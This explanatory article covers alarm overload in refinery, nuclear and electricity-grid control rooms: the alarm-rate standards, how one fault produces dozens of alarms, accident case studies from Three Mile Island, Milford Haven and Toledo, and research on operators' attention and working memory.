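# Alarm Overload in Control Rooms and Task-Based Assistants for Operators

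## What do control-room operators watch, and what counts as too many alarms?

A control room is where a few people run a large installation, such as a refinery, a nuclear plant or a national electricity grid, most of which they cannot see. These operators rely on measurements on screens and on alarms, which signal that something has gone wrong and they need to act. Alarm overload occurs when alarms arrive faster than operators can read and judge them. It is a long-standing problem in the oil and chemical industries, where investigators have linked it to several serious accidents, and it now affects electricity grids too. The usual remedy is to cut the number of alarms and group them. A newer proposal, mainly for grids, is to replace the alarms with a ranked list of tasks.

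### The desk and the work

Sensors on pipes, pumps, power lines and transformers measure quantities such as pressure, temperature, voltage and current, and show whether a valve or switch is open or closed. Software collects the readings and sends them to the control room. On grids and pipelines, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, and it also carries the operator's commands back to the equipment. *SCADA standard* (2026), a trade notice, describes this type of automated control architecture as common in industry, utilities and manufacturing.

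Engineers set limits on many of the measurements. When a reading crosses its limit, the system adds a line to the alarm list with the time, the type of alarm and a priority (low, medium or high), and usually sounds a buzzer and flashes a light or a symbol. The operator then acknowledges the alarm, which stops the noise and the flashing but does not fix the fault. The light stays on until the condition returns to normal, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineers' safety body. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a time. A busy list therefore mixes alarms that nobody has looked at yet, alarms that someone is already working on, and alarms left over from faults that nobody can repair today.

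The alarm list is one of many windows on an operator's screens. *Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University study for the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes the desks at AEMO, which runs the electricity system and market of eastern and southern Australia. AEMO has two control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland, with a permanent video link between them and two operators on shift in each. Each desk has three large screens above, mostly for monitoring, and four smaller ones below for closer work. It also has a telephone with speed-dial buttons, a small extra screen for logged events and sometimes a laptop. Operators used 28 separate applications in training scenarios, 10 to 12 of them heavily, and each operator arranges the windows as they prefer. The applications come from several software companies, connect poorly with one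 another and display the same kind of information in different ways.

Goodwin and colleagues also put eye-tracking glasses on two operators during training. One operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, and began by checking the alarm summary, a schematic diagram of the network, the market system and then SCADA. The scenarios were deliberately stressful, so an ordinary shift will have fewer investigations like this. But the sequence gives a fair idea of the work, as the operator started from the alarm and had to piece together the rest of the information.

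Grid operators have three main duties. They watch power flows, which spread across all the available lines according to physics, so a change in one place alters the load in many others. They manage outages, when a line or generator is out of service for maintenance or because of a fault. Before a crew starts work on a line, somebody has to check that the remaining lines can carry its share. Operators also prevent congestion, when a line or transformer would carry more than its safe limit, including overloads that would occur only if another line failed. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts and each is carrying 600. Neither is near its limit, so no alarm on present flow will sound, but if one line fails, the other must take about 1,200. Operators have to anticipate this and either prevent it or have a remedial action ready, meaning a change to the grid such as switching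 a line or altering generation.

In the established arrangement, called supervision, operators watch all the signals and alarms and work out for themselves what to do. The software measures, compares and displays, while the operators decide which alarms share a cause, whether a problem can wait, and what else they need to look up. One strength of supervision is that a person who has watched the whole system all morning may notice something that no engineer thought to put an alarm on. But it also leaves operators to combine all the information themselves, and the proposals for "hypervision" would move part of that job into software.

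### What an alarm is

The International Society of Automation (ISA) writes the main American standard on alarms. Its *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a sound or visible sign of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". A signal is therefore not an alarm if the operator doesn't need to act on it or can wait a week to do so.

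Control systems also produce signals other than alarms. A status message reports a state, such as a pump running. An event is a change worth recording, such as a switch opening on an operator's command. An advance warning counts as an alarm if the operator must respond in time to prevent harm; otherwise, the industry calls it an alert. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) gives the example of an alert that a vessel has reached the temperature at which production can begin, which is useful to know but expected.

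The same guidance counts alarms among a plant's layers of protection. Automatic control keeps the process steady, and automatic trips shut equipment down if the process strays too far. When automatic control is not enough, an alarm gives the operator a chance to step in before a trip causes a costly shutdown. Where no trip exists, the operator's response may be the last defence. The Energy Institute warns against applying the definition too rigidly, because some alarms that need no physical action still help operators make better decisions later, and removing them can weaken operators' understanding of events.

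A nuisance alarm is one that needs no response because it is false, repeated, redundant or irrelevant in the current state. By ISA's definition it should not be an alarm, but it still sounds and takes up a line on the list. One common kind is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly while a reading hovers around the alarm limit.

Operators can disagree about which alarms are nuisances. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) had 13 qualified operators from one British plant work through the same simulated disturbance and sort its 28 alarms by usefulness. For one alarm, five operators chose "action", three "check", four "noted" and one "nuisance". Agreement across all 28 alarms was 0.175, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no reliability, and a second scenario with six operators gave 0.196. Researchers usually want 0.8 before drawing serious conclusions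 from such ratings. A plant that asks only one operator which alarms to delete may therefore get an answer that its other operators don't share.

### The limits in the standards

Alarm rate is the number of new alarms reaching one operator in a set period, usually ten minutes. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. In practice, a flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive within ten minutes, and the IChemE Safety Centre counts it as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

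Most of the limits in use come from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a body of industrial companies. It first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is the American standard, and ISA was still publishing guidance based on that edition in 2024. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is the international standard, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. The table takes EEMUA's limits mainly from the Energy Institute's summary of the 2013 edition, and those of ISA and IEC from the IChemE Safety Centre.

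| Measure | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per ten minutes, steady running | Under 1 very likely acceptable; 2 manageable; 5 likely over-demanding; more than 10 very likely unacceptable | About 1 as the target; about 2 tolerable |
| Peak rate per ten minutes | Under 10 manageable; 20 to 100 hard to cope with; over 100 excessive | No more than 10 |
| Time above the peak limit, or in flood | Under 1% | Under 1% |
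| Split between low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | About 80%, 15%, 5% |
| Alarms that stay active for long periods | Under 10 on average | Under 5 |

The Energy Institute expects that an operator who gets more than 100 alarms in ten minutes will abandon the alarm system. The split between priorities also matters, because a "high" label stops being useful once a third of the alarms on the list have it.

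Many plants have far more alarms than these targets allow. Two alarms every ten minutes come to 288 a day, but the trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that chemical plants commonly have thousands a day.

### One hour, classified

Here is an invented hour at one operator's desk.

| Ten minutes from | New alarms | State |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 | Normal |
| 09:10 | 0 | Normal |
| 09:20 | 14 | Flood begins |
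| 09:30 | 8 | Flood continues |
| 09:40 | 4 | Flood over |
| 09:50 | 3 | Normal |

The operator receives 30 alarms in the hour, an average of five per ten minutes. That is well over the ISA and IEC target and equals the figure that EEMUA 191 treats as over-demanding. The peak of 14 exceeds the ISA and IEC ceiling of ten and falls in a gap between EEMUA's "manageable" and "hard to cope with" categories. The flood lasts 20 minutes, a third of the hour, because it ends only when the count drops below five, and there are still eight alarms after 09:30.

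Suppose 18 of the alarms had low priority (60%), seven medium (23%) and five high (17%). The high-priority share is more than three times its target. It also exceeds the 15% at which the plant's engineers should step in, according to an example table from the control-system maker Emerson.

The standards include both the average alarm rate and floods because the same 30 alarms, spread evenly at five per interval, would give the same average but no flood. The result also depends on where the intervals begin and end. If the 14 alarms had straddled 09:20, with seven on each side, no fixed interval would have had more than ten, although the operator would have had just as much to handle. If one chattering sensor had produced nine of the 14, fixing it would have cut that interval to five alarms and removed the flood.

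Engineers normally calculate these figures over a month, so a single hour is not enough to show that an alarm system is failing. One per cent of a 30-day month is a little over seven hours, so a desk could have 20 such floods in that time and still meet the target.

### How firm the numbers are

The three documents agree closely, mostly because the later ones followed the earlier ones, so their agreement adds little evidence that the numbers are right. Atkinson traces EEMUA 191 to a survey of alarm systems that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out in the 1990s for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. ISA then adopted largely similar values, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by the engineers David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, and IEC revised its standard in 2022 to follow ISA's. Plants often copy the figures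 straight into their own targets, according to Chemical Engineering.

The reasoning behind these targets is plausible. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process start to recover before the next alarm. According to the Energy Institute's summary, EEMUA 191 allows operators to spend no more than a third of their time on alarms. If the two-and-a-half-minute investigation at AEMO is typical, a third of an operator's time covers 1.3 alarms every ten minutes, which is close to the official target. However, a single observation is weak evidence of what is typical.

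Experiments suggest a higher limit. Strobhar and Harvey describe two studies at Louisiana State University for the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors. In one, students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but slowed down at 20. In the other, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers faced between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form because 30 alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each. They kept up with the more urgent alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

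Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the official limits are conservative. That is fair for the task they tested, which was answering alarms with no phone calls or other work. Twenty-six seconds is enough to deal with a simple alarm on a simulator, but much less than the AEMO operator needed to find out what an alarm meant. Chemical Engineering gives a stricter limit than the experiments suggest, saying that operators can perhaps manage ten simple alarms in ten minutes, but not for many such periods in a row.

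ISA and IEC wrote their standards for the process industries, such as refineries and chemical works, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust the benchmarks to their own conditions. A grid operator who adopts the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is therefore using a figure meant for a different job. Strobhar and Harvey argue that a limit on alarm rate has little meaning unless it also states how much other work the operator has.

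## How do alarms multiply, and what has happened when they did?

Engineers add alarms to a control system over many years, and a single fault can then set off dozens of them at once. One example is a fault on a busbar, a thick metal conductor that joins several power lines and transformers in a substation. Suppose a busbar joins four lines and two transformers, each through its own circuit breaker, a heavy switch that can interrupt a short circuit. An insulator cracks, and current jumps from the busbar to earth. Protection relays, which detect short circuits, open all six breakers within about a tenth of a second. The busbar is dead and the short circuit is over, but alarms are filling the operator's screens. The alarm counts in this example are illustrative, because every grid company sets up its alarms differently.

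### How one fault becomes 41 alarms

In older control rooms, every alarm needed its own lamp on a panel and its own wire to the equipment. Engineers had to pay for the wiring and find room for the lamp, sometimes by giving up an older alarm. On such a panel, the busbar fault might have lit seven lamps, one for the protection and one for each breaker. In software, an engineer can add an alarm by picking a measurement and typing in a limit. ABB Review (2007) describes how easily this leads to large numbers of isolated alarms, and puts the load at many industrial plants above 2,000 alarms a day for each operator. ABB, which publishes the journal, makes control systems and sells help with alarm management, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

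Most alarms seem sensible when they are added. A safety review asks for one, a supplier delivers a machine with a dozen already set, or a manager wants one after a mistake. Deleting an alarm is harder to justify, because somebody may need it one day. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected* describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them at top priority. Its operators said the priorities gave them no idea which alarm to answer first. A North Sea oil platform had 189 "emergency" alarms, against a benchmark of about 20 for each operator.

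Control software usually compares each reading only with its own limit, so one fault produces an alarm for every reading it disturbs. The busbar has two separate protection schemes, so that one still works if the other fails, and each raises an alarm. Each of the six breakers raises one alarm because it has opened and another because its relay has operated. The loss of voltage on all three phases, the separate conductors of an alternating-current system, adds three more. The power that used to flow through the busbar takes other routes, so two neighbouring lines exceed their limits and the voltage falls too low at two nearby substations, which adds four alarms and brings the total to 21.

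Backup equipment can account for a large share of the alarms. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, four parallel sets of equipment protect the reactor. Engineers there found that a rule of one alarm per cause could cut 696 alarms to 233, according to *Synopsis*, a BP employee's notes from a meeting on alarm floods (Campbell Brown, 1997).

Then one of the overloaded lines settles close to its limit and its alarm chatters, returning seven times in ten minutes as demand fluctuates. That brings the total to 28. A few busy signals can produce a large share of a system's alarms. Sizewell B had about 11,000 alarms in 1997, but 70 signals produced half of its more important alarms that March.

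A fifth line at the substation has been off since the morning for maintenance. The work has set off three alarms, for zero voltage, protection out of service and low gas pressure in the breaker. They arrived before the fault, so they don't add to the count of new alarms, but they take up space on the list among alarms that matter. Process plants have the same problem when a pump is stopped on purpose and the low-flow alarm downstream stays on. At Sizewell B, alarm activity rose and fell with the time of day and the day of the week, and routine maintenance caused many of the alarms.

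So far, all the alarms have come from SCADA, but other applications now add their own. A program that tests what would happen if another line failed lists five possible overloads. The equipment-monitoring system flags each of the six breakers for inspection, and the market system reports two generators that can no longer deliver their full output. That brings the total to 41.

| What happens | New alarms | Running total |
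|---|---|---|
| Two protection schemes operate | 2 | 2 |
| Six breakers open and their six relays operate | 12 | 14 |
| Voltage disappears on three phases | 3 | 17 |
| Two lines and two substations nearby cross their limits | 4 | 21 |
| One line's load hovers at its limit | 7 | 28 |
| The "what if another line fails" program finds overloads | 5 | 33 |
| Equipment monitoring asks for breaker inspections | 6 | 39 |
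| The market system reports restricted generators | 2 | 41 |

If these all arrive within ten minutes, the operator gets four times as many alarms as the usual threshold for a flood, but has only about three problems to deal with: a dead busbar, the strain on the neighbouring grid and the risk that another failure would make the situation worse. The operator also has to find these problems across four lists, each with its own layout, names and colours. The same line may appear in SCADA under a code and in the market system under the names of two towns.

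Grid companies add alarms when they modernise. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) write that upgrades to protection and control have typically brought "a vast increase in the number of alarms or data points". They work for the French and Dutch grid companies, an American electricity research institute and a Dutch university. They give no figures and use the point to argue for hypervision, but the claim is plausible, since a digital relay can report many more signals than the mechanical one it replaces. They also expect more sensors along power lines and more construction to connect wind and solar farms. Each construction project requires switching off part of the existing grid, and equipment that is off tends to leave alarms active.

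### What surveys and logs have counted

The best-known measurements come from a 1990s survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) summarises the results. The team visited four refineries, five chemical plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant and a gas terminal. According to Campbell Brown's notes, Bransby reported interim findings of high average alarm rates, floods during upsets, many alarms of little importance, and many nuisance alarms from repeats and out-of-service equipment. Some sites averaged more than one alarm every two minutes, or over 700 a day. Atkinson, citing the survey, gives an industry average of two to four alarms per ten minutes, or roughly 290 to 580 a day.

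Bransby put the cost of avoidable incidents at up to £1 million a year for each site. The survey team also found that only the nuclear station had a written response for every alarm, according to Foord. The survey covered only fourteen sites, but HSE concluded in its report that the problem was widespread in industry and preventable, according to *Alarm management*, a Human Factors 101 guide for safety specialists.

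Nuclear plants had higher counts than refineries. At the same meeting, Jenkinson gave typical figures from an international survey: 16,000 alarms a day during commissioning, 500 a day early in a plant's working life, and 600 a minute in an alarm flood. The targets were 24 a day and six a minute. Sizewell B averaged 730 important alarms a day, and would have had about 6,500 without the software that filtered and grouped them.

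Averages like these can hide surges during incidents. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators normally received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a human factors briefing. During one incident they received 8,500, or about 12 a minute.

*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives alarm rates for one desk at the Ohio refinery. The desk averaged 4.85 alarms an hour in January 2022, fewer than one every ten minutes, and 8.13 in March. In July, when the refinery was starting up after a long shutdown, the average rose to 31 an hour. A modern plant can therefore meet the official targets in normal operation and still have far too many alarms when conditions change.

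Ships have much larger totals. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* covers 11 ships over about 2,000 days of operation and 40 million alarm-related events, or around 20,000 a day. Some of these events may not be new alarms, because logs often also record when an operator acknowledges an alarm or a reading returns to normal, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the refinery's. Still, Lloyd's Register found too many alarms during upsets and an "overwhelming number of nuisance alarms". Comparable counts for electricity grids are hard to find, so the evidence of overload there comes more from people who work in control rooms, such as Marot and colleagues, than from published logs.

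Official accident reports better show how alarm floods affect decisions, though they too come mostly from outside the grid. The best-known alarm failure on a grid, which preceded the North American blackout of 2003, was a loss of alarms rather than a flood.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

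The operators saw the valve's indicator light go out and assumed the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the command. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, while the reactor as a whole was running short of water.

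More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

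The operators missed the open valve, although there were other signs of it. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, but they were used to high temperature readings there because of a long-running leak. The instruments for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main console. By the time a newly arrived supervisor had the line closed, the reactor was badly short of water, and about half of its core melted.

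The commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident and that the operators' actions made it serious. It attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The alarms were one part of the control-room problem. A shorter list of alarms would have made it easier to think, but it wouldn't have shown the valve's position, because the plant had no instrument that measured it.

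### Milford Haven, 1994

The accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, developed more slowly. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the unit that first separates crude oil, and the disturbance spread to other units. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant before around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

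A valve at the outlet of a distillation column had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave, so it overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to the flare. A large drum there was supposed to catch any liquid, but it filled up too. Liquid then surged into the drum's outlet pipe, which corrosion had weakened, and the pipe broke.

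The operators had screens for separate parts of the process but no good overview that might have shown more liquid entering the column than leaving it. HSE's investigators found that two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. At one every 2.4 seconds, they hardly had time to read each alarm, and they missed the warnings that the flare drum was filling.

HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the alarms among several causes of the accident, along with the faulty valve, inadequate maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, poor screen graphics and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. According to the summary, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It probably also made the other faults harder to discover,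 since an operator who doubted the valve reading would have needed time to compare it with flows and levels elsewhere.

Human Factors 101 quotes three HSE recommendations that fit this mixed verdict: safety-critical alarms should stand out, alarms should be limited to a number that an operator can monitor, and the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on a person answering an alarm. The third could still be necessary at a plant that followed the first two perfectly.

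### Toledo, 2022

Nearly three decades later, a refinery that BP operated near Toledo, Ohio, had a similar accident. Early on 20 September 2022, a leak led to the shutdown of one unit, and problems spread to others. From about seven o'clock until after the fire that evening, the desk in charge of the affected units, normally staffed by one operator, received at least ten alarms in all but two ten-minute periods. CSB counted 3,712 alarms in just under 12 hours, an average of 52 every ten minutes.

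At 5:41 p.m., as one vessel was getting too full, an operator opened a valve and sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a tower elsewhere in the refinery. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10, shown in the colour reserved for high priority. There were 55 alarms between then and 6:17, when an operator radioed the workers outside, just after a second, more urgent level alarm. Two of those workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum to drain it and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46, and the fire killed them both.

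The operators did have an alarm that pointed to the source, a warning of high flow from the gas plant to the drum. It was the most frequent alarm in the 75 minutes before the fire, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. Six alarms, including this one, accounted for 47% of the 765 that arrived in that period. When it first appeared, it was perhaps the most useful information on the screen, though by the usual measures it looked like a nuisance. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04. An operator had also shelved the tower's two high-level alarms while the tower was filling.

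CSB found that the immediate cause was the release of naphtha from the drum, and listed the alarm flood among five contributing factors. The others were weak safeguards against overfilling, the failure to shut the unit down or put it into a safe holding state, poor handling of abnormal situations, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Naphtha had reached the same drum by the same route in 2019, but the refinery had added no automatic protection. CSB wrote only that operators "might have" recognised where the liquid was coming from if they had been less overloaded. That caution seems right, because fewer alarms would have improved their chance of finding the source but not guaranteed it. An automatic cut-off would not have depended on the operators finding the source.

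The refinery's monthly figures had given little warning. The desk met ISA's targets in most months of 2022, because a monthly average can hide one terrible day. CSB therefore recommended that ISA add targets for single floods, such as their length and peak rate. ISA had not yet done so in May 2025, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 41* (2025). The refinery's new owner already analyses floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each time a desk exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 21* (2025).

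## Why can showing an operator more information make decisions worse?

Reading information takes time and attention, and operators need both to make decisions. More information helps if they can read it before they have to act. Otherwise it delays the decision, interrupts their thinking or hides the one fact that matters.

### The arithmetic of a busy desk

Suppose an operator needs 45 seconds for each alarm. Ten alarms in ten minutes would take 450 seconds, or 75% of the operator's time. Twenty would take 900 seconds, but ten minutes has only 600, so the operator wouldn't get to about seven of them. The assumed 45 seconds lies between the 19 to 26 seconds that operators spent on simple alarms in a simulator and the two and a half minutes that one AEMO operator spent investigating an alarm. At two and a half minutes each, four alarms would fill the ten minutes.

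Delays begin well before the operator is fully occupied, because alarms don't arrive at even intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average number of unfinished alarms as u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. This count includes the alarm the operator is working on. The probability of having exactly n unfinished alarms is (1 − u) × uⁿ, and multiplying each n by its probability and adding up the results gives the average.

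| Alarms per ten minutes | Share of time (u) | Average unfinished alarms | Average time until an alarm is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 0.2 | 53 seconds |
| 5 | 37.5% | 0.6 | 72 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 3 | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 90% | 9 | 7.5 minutes |
| 13 | 97.5% | 39 | 30 minutes |

Going from 10 alarms to 12 adds a fifth to the work but triples the backlog. An operator who also has to handle phone calls and planning falls behind at a lower alarm rate than the table shows.

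The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently, at a steady average rate, and that the operator can keep up in the long run. Floods break all three assumptions. One fault sets off many alarms together, the rate jumps within seconds, and u stays above 100% for a while. During that time the backlog keeps growing, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Timing also matters when the total is the same. Ten alarms in ten minutes cause no queue if they come exactly one minute apart, because the operator finishes each in 45 seconds, but if they all come at once, the last one waits almost seven minutes before the operator looks at it.

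A shared cause can also make alarms easier to handle. Chemical Engineering divides the response to an alarm into noticing it, investigating, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking that it worked, and notes that operators can do some of these steps for several alarms at once. The 41 alarms from the busbar fault described earlier would take about 31 minutes to handle one by one, but much less if the operator recognised the fault after the first few. The harm from an alarm flood therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator sees what the alarms have in common.

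### Experiments that raised the alarm rate

The experiments at Louisiana State University, in which people slowed down only at high alarm rates, broadly fit this arithmetic. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the student experiment in full. Each of the 39 volunteers ran ten scenarios, five with alarms listed by time and five with alarms grouped by category. The students responded faster with the grouped list.

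*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) describes the experiment with 25 working operators. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Alarms took up just under half of their time at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, alarms required more time than the operators had, so a queue formed. Grouping the alarms made no significant difference to these operators.

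Experience seems to matter mainly when alarms are frequent. According to Chemical Processing, when the professionals repeated part of the student experiment, they did about as well as the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. It may therefore be hard to judge from a quiet shift how well an operator would handle an alarm flood.

The speed at which alarms arrive may also do more harm than clutter. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton had people pick out target alarms from a stream in which 2%, 6% or 10% were targets. New information arrived every one, four or eight seconds. Speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. Even the slowest stream delivered 75 alarms in ten minutes, so the result applies to alarm floods rather than ordinary shifts.

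### Limits on memory and attention

People use working memory to hold facts in mind for a few seconds while they think about them. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items. Cowan's figure applies when people get little help from long-term memory or grouping, as *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains.

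*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan asked people to recall lists of single words or of word pairs they had already learned, while preventing them from silently repeating the words. Participants remembered about three chunks however long the list was, and a familiar pair counted as one chunk, just as a single word did. Experienced operators probably benefit in the same way. An operator who recognises a busbar fault can treat the 14 alarms from its protection and breakers as one fact, while a trainee may see 14 separate facts. The memory limit therefore can't be converted into a maximum number of alarms, but three or four unrelated problems could be enough to reach it.

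People also mix up the things they remember. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word at a time. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely one that wasn't on it. An operator might remember that one line is at 96% of its limit and another at 104%, but mix up which is which. Looking the figures up again takes time.

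Alarms also interrupt other work. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, taught 300 students a cycle of seven small tasks, with the word UNRAVEL as a reminder of the order. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box, then resume where they had stopped. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students did tasks out of order, and those averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. The extra errors came on the first step after the interruption, because the students had lost their place. They still did the tasks themselves as accurately as before.

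Acknowledging an alarm can easily take three or four seconds. An operator taking a line out of service has to operate several switches in a fixed order, and could skip or repeat one after glancing at a new alarm. Ticking off each step on a written list should reduce the risk, so the students' error rates are a poor guide to how often operators make these mistakes in a control room.

People who are concentrating hard can also fail to hear an alarm. Dehais and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014) by having 28 pilots each make two landings in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during each landing, one in calm conditions and the other while the pilot was dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All 28 noticed the alarm in calm conditions, but 11 failed to report it or react properly during the windshear. Practice seemed to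 help, since only three of the pilots who had first heard the alarm in calm conditions missed it in the windshear. There was only one alarm to hear, so demanding work can make people miss an alarm even without an alarm flood.

Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, found the same effect in a real aeroplane. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew for about an hour while an instructor gave them difficult tasks such as simulated engine failures. They had to press a button whenever they heard one of two short sounds, and on average they responded to 61.9% of the roughly 180 target sounds. This probably overstates how often pilots miss sounds, because the researchers excluded some volunteers who missed too few for the analysis and counted any response slower than two seconds as a miss.

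The effect also seems to depend on the kind of work. *The unnoticed zoo*, a paper on missed sounds in music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues later failed to find such an effect in four experiments where the main task was listening. Control-room work is mostly visual, so the cockpit results are probably the better guide. But a control-room alarm usually stays on the list after the sound stops, so an operator who doesn't hear it can still find it later. Not hearing an alarm is also different from ignoring it out of distrust, which operators may do after many false alarms.

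### Losing the overview

Researchers who study control rooms use the term directed attention for the skill of moving your own and your colleagues' attention to the right place at the right time. During a fault, operators have to keep the plant or grid stable while they work out what went wrong. An alarm may be a reason to switch from one job to the other, but operators can't judge that without some idea of what the alarm means and how it fits with everything else. On an old wall panel, where each alarm had a fixed place, the whole crew could get a rough idea of this at a glance from the pattern of lamps. When the same information is spread over many screens, operators have to choose a screen before they know whether it shows anything important.

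The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes a 1984 experiment by Kragt that compared a panel of lamps, a similar layout on a screen and a text list that showed alarms one after another. Twenty-four chemical-plant trainees, working on a simulated process, did worst with the text list, especially when there were many alarms. Kragt's explanation was that the list made patterns hard to recognise. The evidence is mixed, though. In another experiment covered in the report, ten people detected abnormal events about equally well with a panel and with a more advanced screen display.

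Lists also hide whatever doesn't fit on the screen. In the regulator's experiment, operators disliked having alarms on pages they couldn't see, but most stopped scrolling when they got busy, so nobody was likely to read an alarm on the second page.

Using separate applications adds more work. Suppose a forecast warns that a power line may overload at six o'clock. The operator wants to know how much the line is carrying now, whether a neighbouring line will be back from maintenance by then, and whether a nearby generator could reduce its output. As in the busbar example, the applications may use different names for the same line. SCADA shows the line's current in amperes, while the market system shows generators' output in megawatts for each trading period.

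The operator first has to find the right page in each application, then convert the names, units and times to a common form, and then link the records by checking that they refer to the same equipment at the same moment. If this takes six look-ups of 20 seconds each, two minutes pass before the operator starts comparing possible actions. The operator also has to keep codes and figures in mind throughout, which makes the mix-ups that Oberauer found more likely. An alarm between two look-ups can make the operator lose track, as happened to the students whom Altmann and colleagues interrupted.

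The number of displays may matter less than how easily operators can move between them. When many alarms were coming in, the nuclear operators found it hard to match an alarm on a panel to its line in the text list. They found it fairly easy to go from the same panel to the plant diagrams because of the panel's layout.

### Experiments in which fewer alarms made little difference

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested whether operators make better decisions when software removes some of their alarms. Six two-person crews of professional operators each went through 16 disturbances in a full simulator at Halden, Norway. The software removed none, about half or about three-quarters of the alarms, and the researchers also varied how the remaining alarms appeared on the screens. They measured the state of the plant and the operators' actions, workload and situation awareness, meaning their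 grasp of what was happening and what would probably happen next.

Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively, and removing alarms had little effect on most of the measures. The effects that did appear mostly depended on how complicated the disturbance was. Still, ten of the 12 operators ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked the full set of alarms last.

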